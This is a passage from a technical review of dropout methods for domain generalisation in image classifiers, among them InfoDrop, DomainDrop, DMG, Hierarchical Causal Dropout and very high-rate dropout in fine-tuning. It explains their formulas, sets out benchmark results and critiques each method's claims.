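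RSC may fail here because colour occupies more than a third of the features, so muting a third leaves much of it in place. Selecting the model by its accuracy on held-out source images may also contribute. Following colour gives 85% accuracy on those images and following shape gives 75%, so this selection rule rejects any version of the network that has stopped using colour. However, changing the rule raised accuracy on the unseen domain only to 13.8%, which is still far worse than guessing.

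### Other ways of choosing what to remove

Adversarial dropout is older than RSC and closer to a worst case. *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2017) starts from a random mask and changes a limited number of its entries to move the network's output as far as possible from the label. It chooses those entries by multiplying each unit's activation by its gradient, which approximates how much removing the unit would change the loss. In the cow example, this product would correctly rank grass texture above horns even if horns had the larger weight.

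Without the limit on changes, the adversary could disconnect the whole layer. Training minimises the usual loss under the random mask plus a weighted loss under the adversarial mask. Park and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the test images resemble the training images. On PACS, Huang and colleagues measured its accuracy at about 83%. This was higher than random removal but lower than the published RSC score, and no higher than two of the three reruns of RSC.

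Schmidt's thesis modifies RSC with tools from research on explaining predictions. One variant, DivCAM, uses class activation maps to push the network towards more diverse features. These maps combine the channels, weighted by their gradients, to show which regions support a class. Unlike RSC's averaged gradients, they vary by position even in a ResNet, because they include the activations. Another variant, ProDrop, compares images with learned prototypes, typical examples of a class or of one of its parts, and applies self-challenging to these. Schmidt found both variants competitive in DomainBed, and DivCAM among the best methods on some datasets.

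Weighted channel dropout, a method from 2019, follows almost the opposite rule to RSC. The more strongly a channel responds to an image, the more likely the method is to keep it, so it mostly removes weak channels. Guo and colleagues measured its accuracy on PACS at 82.58%, compared with 82.67% for RSC and 81.64% for the baseline. The two methods were within a point of each other on every domain. They also differ in other ways, such as the layers they act on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Still, nearly opposite rules gave similar gains in the same setup, which suggests that much of the gain may come from removing features at all, rather than from the choice of which to remove.

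*MAGDrop* (2025) also reverses RSC's rule. It adds random noise to the classifier's weights instead of zeroing features, and gives units with above-average recent gradients less noise. The adjustment is slight, since the multiplier stays between 0.95 and 1.05.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues look at the consistency of gradients instead of their size. They compute a gradient signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter, which is the squared mean of its gradient over the training examples divided by the variance. If four examples give gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the mean is 1, the variance is 0.02 and the ratio is 50. With gradients of 4, −2, 5 and −3, the mean is still 1, but the variance is 12.5 and the ratio is 0.08. The method mutes the activations tied to the parameters with the highest ratios, in 3×3 regions. (The printed formula for the mask would keep them, but the text is clear that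 it should remove them.)

Michalkiewicz and colleagues justify this with an earlier result that links a high ratio to a small gap between training and test loss. Muting the parameters that already have high ratios is supposed to raise the ratios of the rest. They measured a higher average ratio in their network than in the baseline for much of training, and the difference disappeared at convergence. But the earlier result concerns training and test data from the same distribution. If 95% of cows stand on grass, a parameter that detects grass gets consistent gradients too, so the ratio cannot separate core features from spurious ones any better than gradient size can.

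Replacing gradient size with this ratio raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points in the four comparisons on PACS. Accuracy reached 84.43% with square regions, and rose to 85.84% when the network also learned a separate dropout rate for each of its four blocks. The method learns these rates by updating the network on part of each batch, then adjusting the rates according to the loss on the remaining images whose outputs differ most from those of that part. The full method also beat RSC on Office-Home, by 65.28% to 63.12%, and on a reduced version of DomainNet with 126 classes, by 65.13% to 62.67%.

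Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tried 1,296 fixed combinations of rates. The best reached 85.37%, with rates of 0 in the first two blocks, 0.2 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth. Random channel dropout, by contrast, did not improve accuracy when applied in the fourth block of PLACE. Guo and colleagues suggested that careful guidance might overcome this problem, and the success of targeted masks in the later blocks fits that suggestion.

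## Dropping the features that reveal the domain

RSC removes the features a prediction depends on most, whether they represent a cow's outline or the grass behind it. Several groups have instead tried removing the features that reveal most about the kind of picture. A channel that responds differently to photographs and cartoons will probably respond differently to sketches too, and a classifier that depends on it may then fail. Some of these methods measure how well a feature reveals the domain, while InfoDrop, an early one, assumes that texture changes between domains and shape stays the same.

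### Removing repetitive texture

Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. They tend to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, tried to reduce this reliance with InfoDrop, a form of dropout that targets texture. InfoDrop uses the fact that texture repeats. A patch of fur looks like the patches around it, while an edge or an eye differs from its surroundings.

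InfoDrop measures this with self-information, the negative logarithm of a patch's probability given its surroundings. It estimates this for a patch p as

I(p) = −log Σ exp(−‖p − p′‖²/2h²) + constant,

where the sum runs over all patches p′ in a square around p, and h sets how similar two patches must be to count as alike. The chance of zeroing the layer's output at that position is proportional to exp(−I/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.

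The sum roughly counts the similar patches nearby. In a 5×5 neighbourhood, a patch of clear sky has 25 matches (including itself), a patch on a straight edge has 5, and a corner has 1. At a temperature of 1, their chances of removal are in the ratio 25 : 5 : 1. At 0.5 the ratio is 625 : 25 : 1, so InfoDrop removes almost only sky. At an infinite temperature all three chances are equal, and InfoDrop becomes ordinary dropout.

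After training, Shi and colleagues switch InfoDrop off and fine-tune the network on intact images, so that its internal statistics fit the images it will see at test time. To check what the network had learned, they cut test images into a 4×4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys shape but keeps texture. An ordinary network retained 93.0% of its accuracy on intact images, while a network trained with InfoDrop retained 79.9%. The larger drop shows that the InfoDrop network relied more on shape.

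On PACS with three source domains, InfoDrop raised average accuracy from 79.7% to 82.3%. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on sketches, 2.4 on paintings, 1.7 on cartoons and 0.1 on photos. As with PLACE and RSC, sketches account for most of the gain. The reason is fairly clear for InfoDrop, since sketches have little texture.

Shi and colleagues also compared guided with random removal outside PACS. They trained a network on general photographs, then tested whether it could distinguish five kinds of bird after seeing one example of each. Accuracy was 35.2% without dropout, 35.5% with random dropout in the same layers and 37.9% with InfoDrop at a temperature of 1. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from choosing which features to remove.

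InfoDrop works best in early layers. When Shi and colleagues trained on sketches and tested on paintings, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.1% with InfoDrop in the layers up to the first residual block, but only to about 29% when they extended it to the second or third. Later layers hold more abstract features, so local repetition is less meaningful there.

Shape alone is not enough, however. As Shi and colleagues pushed the network further towards shape, accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sketches first rose and then fell. The best setting differed between the three, and finding it required target data. InfoDrop also lowered accuracy on blurred photographs, by 3.0 points for motion blur, although it raised accuracy by 3.2 points under Gaussian noise. Blur damages edges, which a shape-based network relies on. Edges can also mislead the network, because a fence behind a cow has edges as distinct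 as the cow's.

### DomainDrop

DomainDrop measures which channels reveal the domain instead of assuming that texture does. Guo and colleagues, who had earlier built PLACE, noticed that the average activation of many channels in a standard network varies widely between domains. They attach a small classifier, called a domain discriminator, to each of the four main blocks of a ResNet. Each discriminator averages every channel over the image and applies one linear layer to predict whether the image is, say, a photo, a painting or a sketch.

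For each image, the score of channel j is

sⱼ = wⱼāⱼ,

where āⱼ is the channel's average activation and wⱼ is the discriminator's weight for the image's true domain. A high score means that the channel contributes a lot to the correct domain prediction. DomainDrop then removes a third of the channels at random, with high scorers more likely to go.

In the published formula, the chance of removal is proportional to the score, which makes no sense for negative scores. The code released by Guo and colleagues solves this by rescaling each image's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For a sketch of a horse and a layer with four channels, the numbers might be as follows.

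| Channel responds to | Average activation | Weight for "sketch" | Score | Rescaled score | Chance of removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white background | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 52 |
| thin dark lines | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 35 |
| four legs | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 13 |
| colour | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.00 | 0 |

DomainDrop removes a third of the channels, rounded down, which here means one of the four. To choose it, DomainDrop draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each channel, computes the key r^(1/s) from the rescaled score s, and removes the channel with the largest key. Suppose the draws are 0.40, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. The keys are then 0.40, 0.59, 0.13 and 0, so DomainDrop removes the channel for thin dark lines, even though the channel for the white background was more likely to be removed. In a layer with 512 channels, it removes the 168 with the largest keys.

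Like PLACE, DomainDrop acts on one randomly chosen block per training step, but it chooses from all four blocks. At test time the network uses every channel.

The last component is a consistency loss. The network processes each image twice with different masks, and the loss penalises any difference between the two sets of class probabilities. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, in both directions. If one pass gives "horse" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other gives 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.27. When the two passes agree, the penalty is zero, even if both are wrong. DomainDrop first softens the probabilities by dividing the class scores by 5. If one mask removes the white background and the other keeps it, the network can reduce the loss by making a prediction that doesn't depend on the background.

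### What each component adds

Guo and colleagues tested the components on PACS and Office-Home with a ResNet-18, averaging over five runs.

| Training | PACS sketches (%) | PACS average (%) | Office-Home average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.67 | 81.00 | 63.59 |
| Guided removal, each block active half the time | 83.15 | 85.06 | 65.30 |
| The same, with the consistency loss | 83.71 | 85.74 | 65.88 |
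| Guided removal, one random block per step | 83.74 | 85.94 | 65.96 |
| The same, with the consistency loss (full DomainDrop) | 84.83 | 86.66 | 66.59 |

Guided removal alone adds 4.1 points on PACS, and about 70% of that gain again comes from sketches. Limiting removal to one block adds another 0.9 points, and the consistency loss adds 0.7 more. The exact removal rate matters little, since accuracy stayed more than 4 points above the baseline with anything from 16% to 67% of the channels removed. On Office-Home, the three gains rank in the same order and the full gain is 3.0 points.

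The table has no row for removing the same number of channels at random, so it doesn't show how much the discriminator contributes. PLACE allows a rough comparison. Removing random channels from any one of its four blocks gave 83.85% accuracy on PACS, compared with 85.94% for guided removal without the consistency loss. This suggests that guidance adds about two percentage points, although PLACE had a slightly stronger baseline and a rising dropout rate. The consistency loss could also be added to random masks, but the paper doesn't report results for that combination.

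Even those two points are uncertain because of how the discriminators are connected to the main network. The paper places a gradient reversal layer in front of each discriminator and says this protects the main network by cutting off the discriminator's gradient. In the code from Guo and colleagues, the layer instead multiplies the gradient by a negative number, whose size the paper gives as 0.25. A reversed gradient trains the main network to make the domains harder to tell apart. This is itself a method of domain generalisation and doesn't need dropout, so some of the gain may come from it.

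DomainDrop also helped when Guo and colleagues combined it with other methods on PACS. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% with random image augmentation, from 84.6% to 87.2% with the frequency-based augmentation FACT, and from 87.8% to 91.0% with GFNet, a newer network that isn't built from ordinary convolutions.

On DomainNet, Guo and colleagues report an increase in accuracy from 40.50% to 44.37% with a ResNet-50. Their baseline figures match, after rounding, those in *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain Generalization* (Chattopadhyay, Balaji and Hoffman, 2020). Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained that baseline with Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights. Their other baseline, trained with the simpler standard algorithm SGD, did much better.

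| Unseen domain | Baseline with Adam (%) | Baseline with SGD (%) | DomainDrop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 62.20 | 64.04 | 62.93 |
| Infograph | 19.90 | 23.63 | 21.63 |
| Painting | 45.50 | 51.04 | 50.67 |
| Quickdraw | 13.80 | 13.11 | 14.83 |
| Real | 57.50 | 64.45 | 62.70 |
| Sketch | 44.40 | 47.75 | 53.46 |
| Average | 40.50 | 44.00 | 44.37 |

DomainDrop's gain shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.4 when compared against the SGD baseline, and it is behind on four of the six domains. The two papers split the data differently, and DomainDrop was trained with Adam, so it might also improve with SGD. But changing the optimiser raises the baseline's accuracy almost as much as DomainDrop does. DomainDrop's clearest improvement is again on sketches.

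### Distances between domains and the error bound

If DomainDrop works, a trained network's channels should respond more similarly to different domains. Guo and colleagues measured this on PACS by comparing each channel's average activation between domains. The first column below gives the largest distance between any two source domains, and the second gives the average distance from the source domains to the target. The accuracies are the published ResNet-18 results.

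| Method | Between sources | Source to target | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.38 | 7.25 | 81.00 |
| RSC | 8.81 | 7.20 | 85.15 |
| InfoDrop | 7.11 | 6.44 | 82.33 |
| PLACE | 6.45 | 6.17 | 84.51 |
| DomainDrop | 5.15 | 4.09 | 86.66 |

DomainDrop reduces both distances by about 45%, far more than the other methods. But distance predicts accuracy poorly, as the comparison of PLACE with FACT suggested. RSC hardly changes the distances, yet it is more accurate than InfoDrop, even in the reruns where RSC scored below its published result.

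The distances matter to Guo and colleagues because they appear in an error bound:

R_T ≤ Σ πₖRₖ + γ + β + s + ε.

R_T is the loss on the target and Rₖ the loss on source domain k. The weights πₖ sum to 1 and describe the mixture of source domains closest to the target. The distance from that mixture to the target is γ, and β is the largest distance between two source domains. The term s accounts for the limited sample, and ε is the best possible classifier's error on the mixture and the target together.

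The derivation starts from a known bound for one source and one target, in which the target loss is at most the source loss plus the distance between the two domains, plus terms like s and ε. Averaging this bound over the sources with weights πₖ gives a bound that contains the average distance from the sources to the target. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the target to a source is at most the distance from the target to the mixture plus the distance from the mixture to that source. The first of these two distances is γ, and the second is at most β.

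Guo and colleagues bring in dropout only after these steps, by arguing that removing domain-sensitive channels reduces β and γ. This is plausible for β, because the discriminators are designed to detect differences between source domains. For γ, they say only that target features "would become more similar" to source features, "thus potentially reducing" the distance. They don't prove this, and it can be false.

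Suppose a channel responds to filled-in surfaces and has an average activation of 1 in photos, paintings and cartoons, but 0 in sketches, which are bare outlines. The discriminator can't use this channel to distinguish the source domains, so DomainDrop does not single it out for removal. The channel adds nothing to β, but every mixture of the three sources also has an average of 1, so the full difference between the sources and the sketches is added to γ. If the network loses other channels during training, it may depend more on this one. Only the target images could reveal the problem. The measured distance did fall on PACS, from 7.25 to 4.09, but it may not fall on other datasets.

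Reducing the distances β and γ lowers the bound only if the other terms don't increase. Giving every image the same features would bring both distances to zero, but it would raise the source loss and ε.

Another weakness of the proof is that it replaces the distance between complete sets of features with an average over single channels, which ignores combinations. For example, two channels might each be active in half the images of every domain. In the source domains, both are active or both are inactive in every image, while in the target exactly one is active. The distance for each channel is then zero, but the target's combinations never occur in the source domains, so the classifier could misclassify every target image.

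### Keeping some domain-specific features

Chattopadhyay and colleagues doubt that a network should discard every feature specific to one domain. A model trained on clipart, sketches and paintings may later be applied to quick drawings, which resemble sketches much more than paintings. Features specific to sketches could then be useful. Their method, Domain-specific Masks for Generalization (DMG), learns a separate mask for each source domain.

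Each mask holds one number between 0 and 1 per channel, the probability of keeping that channel for images from that domain. In training, DMG draws a random mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities for each image, and learns the probabilities along with the network's weights. A penalty discourages the masks of different domains from overlapping. For two masks m and m′ it is

Σ mⱼm′ⱼ / Σ (mⱼ + m′ⱼ − mⱼm′ⱼ),

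which is 1 if both keep the same channels with certainty and 0 if they have none in common. For masks of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.9) it is 0.35. At test time, DMG multiplies the channels by each domain's probabilities in turn and averages the resulting predictions.

DMG reached 81.46% accuracy on PACS with a ResNet-18, compared with 77.36% for ordinary training in the same setup. Guo and colleagues call this a slight improvement because their own baseline is 81.00%. DMG gained 4.1 points over its own baseline, as much as guided removal gained over its baseline in the first step of DomainDrop.

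AlexNet, an older network, normally has dropout in its last layers, so it can be used to compare random masks with learned ones. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced that dropout with their learned masks, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 73.3% on PACS and from 28.6% to 31.2% on DomainNet. Averaging several predictions may explain part of this gain, but a network that averages predictions from a separate classifier for each source domain did no better than ordinary training with AlexNet on either benchmark.

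The masks do specialise. With clipart held out of DomainNet, AlexNet classified 52.2% of sketches correctly using the sketch mask, and between 44.8% and 48.7% using one of the others. It is less clear that specialising helps on an unseen domain. On clipart, the quickdraw mask alone scored 50.3%, slightly more than the 50.1% for all the masks together. Weighting the masks by how closely an image resembled each source domain made no significant difference, though it should have if the argument for DMG is right. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues varied the overlap penalty from zero to a level that clearly separated the masks, accuracy on unseen domains barely changed, so the gain seems to come from learning masks at all rather than from making them specialise.

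Cross-domain gating (CDG), from *Cross-Domain Gated Learning for Domain Generalization* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2022), adaptively mutes domain-related activations to stop the network from overfitting to domain-specific detail. In *Domain Generalization by Learning and Removing Domain-specific Features*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2022) also aim to remove such features explicitly. According to Guo and colleagues, CDG acts on a single layer and scores 85.80% on PACS with a ResNet-18 and 88.70% with a ResNet-50. The full DomainDrop scores 0.9 points higher with the ResNet-18 and 0.8 points higher with the ResNet-50. Without its consistency loss, DomainDrop scores 85.94% with the ResNet-18, almost the same as CDG.

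### Hierarchical Causal Dropout

In March 2026, Pei, Yang and colleagues introduced Hierarchical Causal Dropout (HCD), the newest method in this group, in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*. They say it separates causal features from spurious ones, which is the strongest claim made for any method in the group.

HCD's main mask comes from a small two-layer network that takes the average activation of each channel and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for it. HCD multiplies each channel by its number, so despite the name, this step scales channels rather than randomly dropping them. It then applies ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.2 so that the classifier doesn't depend on any single channel.

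Several losses train this gate alongside the usual classification loss. One pushes the gate's values towards zero. Another reduces the mutual information between the features and the domain label (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), and a third increases the mutual information between the features and the class. HCD also swaps the mean and spread of each channel between images to imitate a change of style, and penalises features that change as a result.

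HCD computes mutual information as S(features) + S(domain) − S(both), where S is a form of entropy. In the simplest case, where each quantity takes only a few values, S is −log₂ of the chance that two randomly drawn images have the same value. Suppose there are two source domains of equal size, and grass appears in half the images of each. Two random images will agree on whether grass is present half the time, come from the same domain half the time, and do both a quarter of the time. The entropies are therefore 1, 1 and 2 bits, so the mutual information between grass and domain is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

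Pei and colleagues tested HCD on the Camelyon17 dataset, where a model must find tumours in tissue images from an unseen hospital, and on iWildCam, where it must identify animals at unseen camera-trap locations. They started from features learned by ERM, by an earlier method called Bonsai or by HCD, then applied four established methods for learning features that hold across domains. The table gives the range over those four methods, each averaged over five runs.

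| Starting features | Camelyon17 (%) | iWildCam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.6–76.1 | 28.5–28.8 |
| Bonsai | 64.8–76.4 | 25.8–27.6 |
| HCD | 84.3–86.6 | 31.1–33.1 |

The lowest HCD score was 7.9 points above the best competing score on Camelyon17 and 2.3 points above the best on iWildCam. HCD also varied less between runs on Camelyon17, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 5.3 to 10.1 for the other methods.

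The results don't show that the masks are responsible. HCD adds a gate, dropout, style mixing and five further losses, but Pei and colleagues never remove any of them to measure its effect. Style mixing alone could plausibly help on Camelyon17, where hospitals differ in how they stain the tissue. The table also has no row for ERM alone.

HCD's masks don't necessarily select causal features. A causal feature goes with the label because of what the object is, so the relation survives when the surroundings change. HCD looks for features that predict the class but not the domain, and grass can be one of them. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in every source domain, and 95% of the cows but only 5% of the camels stand on grass. Grass then has no mutual information with the domain and 0.71 bits with the class. A core feature that agrees with the class 80% of the time has only 0.28 bits,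 so the losses favour grass.

Grass passes the domain test even if its link to the class reverses between source domains. Suppose 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels stand on grass in one domain, and these proportions are swapped in the second. If each domain has equal numbers of both animals, half its images show grass, so grass alone still doesn't reveal the domain. Grass no longer predicts the class when the two domains are pooled, so nothing in HCD favours keeping it, but the domain loss doesn't favour removing it either. DomainDrop also misses the reversal, because its discriminators receive each channel's average activation but not the class. Colour in Coloured MNIST passes the domain test too, since the two colours are about equally common in each domain and only their link to the label changes.

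Pei and colleagues describe the gate as an intervention. Changing a channel does intervene on the network, and it could show which features the network uses. But learning which features cause the label would require changing the scene, for instance by photographing the same cow on sand. Their evidence that HCD found causal features is a few heatmaps from iWildCam, in which HCD responds to the animal while the other networks respond partly to the background. These are encouraging, but a proper test would use a dataset with a known shortcut and check whether the gate closes the channels that carry it. Until someone runs that test, "domain-independent" would be a more accurate name than "causal".

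### Useful features that reveal the domain

A core feature can also reveal the domain, and then these methods drop it. In the four-channel example, DomainDrop removed the channel for thin dark lines because they are a good sign of a sketch. But in a sketch of a horse, those lines also form the horse's shape.

The conflict is worse when some classes are more common in one domain than in another. Suppose two domains of equal size contain only images of horses and dogs, and horses make up 80% of the images in one and 20% in the other. A perfect horse detector then identifies the domain 80% of the time, so the discriminator gives it a high weight and DomainDrop often removes it. A model whose predictions were fully independent of the domain would have to answer "horse" for the same share of images in both. At a share of 50%, it would be wrong on at least 30% of the images in each domain, and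 no other share would bring the average error below 30%.

The damage is smaller in practice because DomainDrop leaves each channel in place for part of training and uses all of them at test time, while HCD balances independence against accuracy. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their domain loss may suppress subtle causal signals that correlate with the domain, and they included style mixing partly to counter this. In their camera-trap data, the features that identify a species living near only a few of the cameras would be signals of this kind.

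DMG shows that domain-specific features can improve accuracy when the domain is known. On familiar DomainNet domains, a ResNet-50 using the mask for each image's domain was 65.1% accurate, compared with 63.9% for ordinary training. These masks exist only for the training domains, so an unseen domain has no matching mask.

DomainDrop, DMG and HCD also need a domain label for every training image. Benchmarks include these labels, but images collected from the web usually don't have them. With a single source domain, every image has the same label, so a domain discriminator has nothing to learn. InfoDrop still works in this case. When Shi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on PACS photos alone, InfoDrop raised accuracy from 36.7% to 54.3% on sketches and from 34.3% to 41.4% on cartoons, but by only 0.4 points on paintings.

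Where domain labels exist, the method can find only features that differ between the labelled domains. If someone labels pictures of cows and camels by the website they came from, a discriminator will pick out watermarks and image quality, but not grass unless one site has more of it than another.

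## Very high dropout rates and weight swapping in fine-tuning

Random dropout needs no domain labels, so researchers can use it on images of unknown origin. In a paper first released in March 2024 and revised in February 2025, Zhang and Bottou apply it at a far higher rate than usual. They start from a network pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a specific task. In every fine-tuning step, they remove about 90% of the features that the last layer receives.

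Mixout, an older method, randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during fine-tuning instead of removing features. It also gets its best results on unseen domains at very high rates.

### Weakly relevant features

Ordinary training tends to keep a feature only if it lowers the training loss further than all the other features do. Zhang and Bottou call such a feature strongly relevant. A weakly relevant feature adds nothing when all the others are present but helps when some of them are missing. For example, if horns and hide are enough to identify every cow in the source data, legs are weakly relevant. Once the network is confident, gradient starvation leaves almost no signal for learning to use legs. Legs could still help in a target domain where the pictures cut off the animals' heads. Zhang and Bottou call a representation (the set of features that the last layer receives) rich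 if it contains redundant features like these.

A weakly relevant feature becomes necessary when a dropout mask removes every feature that could substitute for it, which rarely happens at low dropout rates. Suppose ten features each predict the label perfectly in the source data. When a mask keeps one of them, it removes the other nine with probability p⁹, where p is the dropout rate. This probability is 0.2% at a rate of 0.5 and 39% at 0.9. At the lower rate, the network nearly always has a substitute for the feature and so does not need to use it.

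This calculation treats each feature as a single unit. The last representation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and a 90% mask leaves about 205 of them. The mask completely removes a feature in 35% of steps if the feature occupies ten units, but in only about one step in 38,000 if it occupies a hundred. Zhang and Bottou did not measure how widely their networks spread each feature, so their explanation of why the method works remains a hypothesis.

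A weakly relevant feature is not necessarily a core feature. Like RSC, heavy dropout can lead a network that relies on horns to use the grass as well. Zhang and Bottou only hope that some of the recovered features will help after a distribution shift.

### Why they mask only the last representation

Zhang and Bottou leave the inner layers unmasked because of the residual connections in their networks. Each block adds its output to its input, so the last representation is a sum,

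Φ(x) = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + …,

where fᵢ is the function that block i computes. Every unit of Φ therefore combines contributions from all the blocks. If a unit receives 0.4 from an early block, 1.1 from a middle one and −0.2 from the last, its value is 1.3, and masking it removes all three contributions at once.

The sum also gives the last layer direct access to features that inner blocks compute but that the pretrained network hardly used for its original task. A network without residual connections doesn't provide this access, and Zhang and Bottou cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning barely changes its inner layers. For a ResNet-50, the sum is only approximate because the bypass goes through extra layers wherever the number of channels changes. A vision transformer keeps the same width throughout, so the formula fits it better.

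### Using existing features and creating new ones

Heavy dropout works in fine-tuning, according to Zhang and Bottou, because fine-tuning is nearly linear. If it changes the pretrained weights θ₀ by a small amount Δ, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δ,

where ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Pretraining has already fixed these responses, and fine-tuning only chooses Δ. The network therefore behaves like a linear model with a very large set of ready-made features. To detect a pattern that the pretrained network does not register at all, fine-tuning would have to change the weights so much that the approximation fails.

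Zhang and Bottou draw on two earlier findings. When several copies of a pretrained network are fine-tuned separately, averaging their weights gives about the same accuracy as averaging their predictions, as one would expect if the output were linear in the weights. Other researchers matched the accuracy of fine-tuning by training only a linear classifier on the activations of all the inner layers.

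Training from scratch differs from fine-tuning because the network has no useful features yet. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 on VLCS from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy on both familiar and unseen domains. Noisy gradients are probably part of the reason. At a rate of 90%, each unit of the last representation receives a gradient in only one step out of ten, and rescaling makes that gradient ten times larger. A network may be unable to learn useful features from such a noisy signal.

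### Results on four benchmarks

Zhang and Bottou tested the method on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita with two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) and the vision transformer ViT-L-16 (304 million). They fine-tuned on three of each dataset's four domains for 10,000 steps, tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and repeated each three times. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from those three domains and measured accuracy on the fourth.

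They compared dropout with ERM, with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, and with weight averaging, which merges the models' weights into one network. Both the ensembles and the weight averages combined either checkpoints saved every 300 steps of one run or the final models from all six settings. Of these alternatives to dropout, weight averaging within one run had the best mean for the transformer and tied for the best mean for the ResNet-50.

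| Unseen domains of | ResNet-50, ERM (%) | ResNet-50, weight average (%) | ResNet-50, 90% dropout (%) | ViT-L-16, ERM (%) | ViT-L-16, weight average (%) | ViT-L-16, 90% dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.3 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Office-Home | 71.4 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| PACS | 87.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 86.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 51.0 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
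| Average | 72.0 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.4 |

Dropout improved the ResNet-50's accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 2.0 points on average. It raised the transformer's average accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4% but did not improve it on Office-Home. The gain was smaller for the transformer, which has twelve times as many parameters, although both networks had learned their features from the same 1.2 million photographs.

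With ResNet-50, even the worst combination of learning rate and weight decay with dropout beat the best result without it on PACS and Office-Home. Adding an ensemble to dropout raised average accuracy from 74.0% to 74.6%, and training the last layer ten times faster instead raised it to 74.3%. Without dropout, the faster last layer gained only 0.7 points over ERM.

### Dropout rates and pretraining

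Accuracy changes smoothly with the dropout rate, as the ResNet-50 results show.

| Dropout rate | VLCS (%) | Office-Home (%) | PACS (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 | 71.4 | 87.3 | 51.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 79.7 | 73.1 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 73.3 |
| 0.9 | 80.1 | 73.6 | 88.5 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.95 | 80.4 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 52.3 | 73.5 |

A dropout rate of 50%, which Srivastava and colleagues recommended for hidden layers in 2014, gives 1.3 of the 2.0 points gained. Raising it to the very high rate adds the other 0.7. On Terra Incognita, that increase accounts for half the gain.

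Pretraining matters at least as much. The ResNet-50 in these tests was pretrained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation, including random erasing, which blanks part of the image. Zhang and Bottou repeated the comparison with an older ResNet-50 pretrained on the same images with a simpler procedure.

| Pretraining | ERM (%) | 90% dropout (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.0 | 70.6 | 0.6 |
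| Heavy augmentation | 72.0 | 74.0 | 2.0 |

With plain pretraining, VLCS gained 1.4 points and the other three benchmarks gained between 0.2 and 0.6. Better pretraining without dropout added 2.0 points. Zhang and Bottou conclude that dropout helps more when the pretrained representation is richer. Their results fit this conclusion, but they compared only two pretrained networks and did not measure richness separately.

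They expect large foundation models (networks pretrained on very broad data) to benefit even more. The transformer result shows that size alone does not guarantee a larger benefit. A model pretrained on far more varied images would be a better test.

### A rerun without the gain

Researchers at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal reran very large dropout for their paper *High-Rate Mixout* and found no benefit. Across five benchmarks, a ResNet-50 averaged 67.35% with very large dropout and 67.77% with ERM. On the four benchmarks that Zhang and Bottou used, it averaged 72.3% with very large dropout and 72.6% with ERM.

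The Montreal group suggests two possible reasons. They used Adam, while Zhang and Bottou used SGD, and they trained for 5,000 steps instead of 10,000 on these four benchmarks. Heavy dropout may well need longer training, since each step updates only a tenth of the last layer's weights.

The baseline may also have included dropout, because the Montreal group's search over settings could give ERM a dropout rate of up to 0.5, as in DomainBed. If the search often picked 0.5, the baseline would have had most of the benefit that Zhang and Bottou measured, leaving little for a higher rate to add. Neither paper tests which explanation is right. Either way, the case for very high dropout is weaker than the original results suggest, because the gain disappears under the standard training procedure.

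### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Very large dropout is meant to make fine-tuning use more of the pretrained features, but fine-tuning can also damage those features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and so leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On average over ten datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%).

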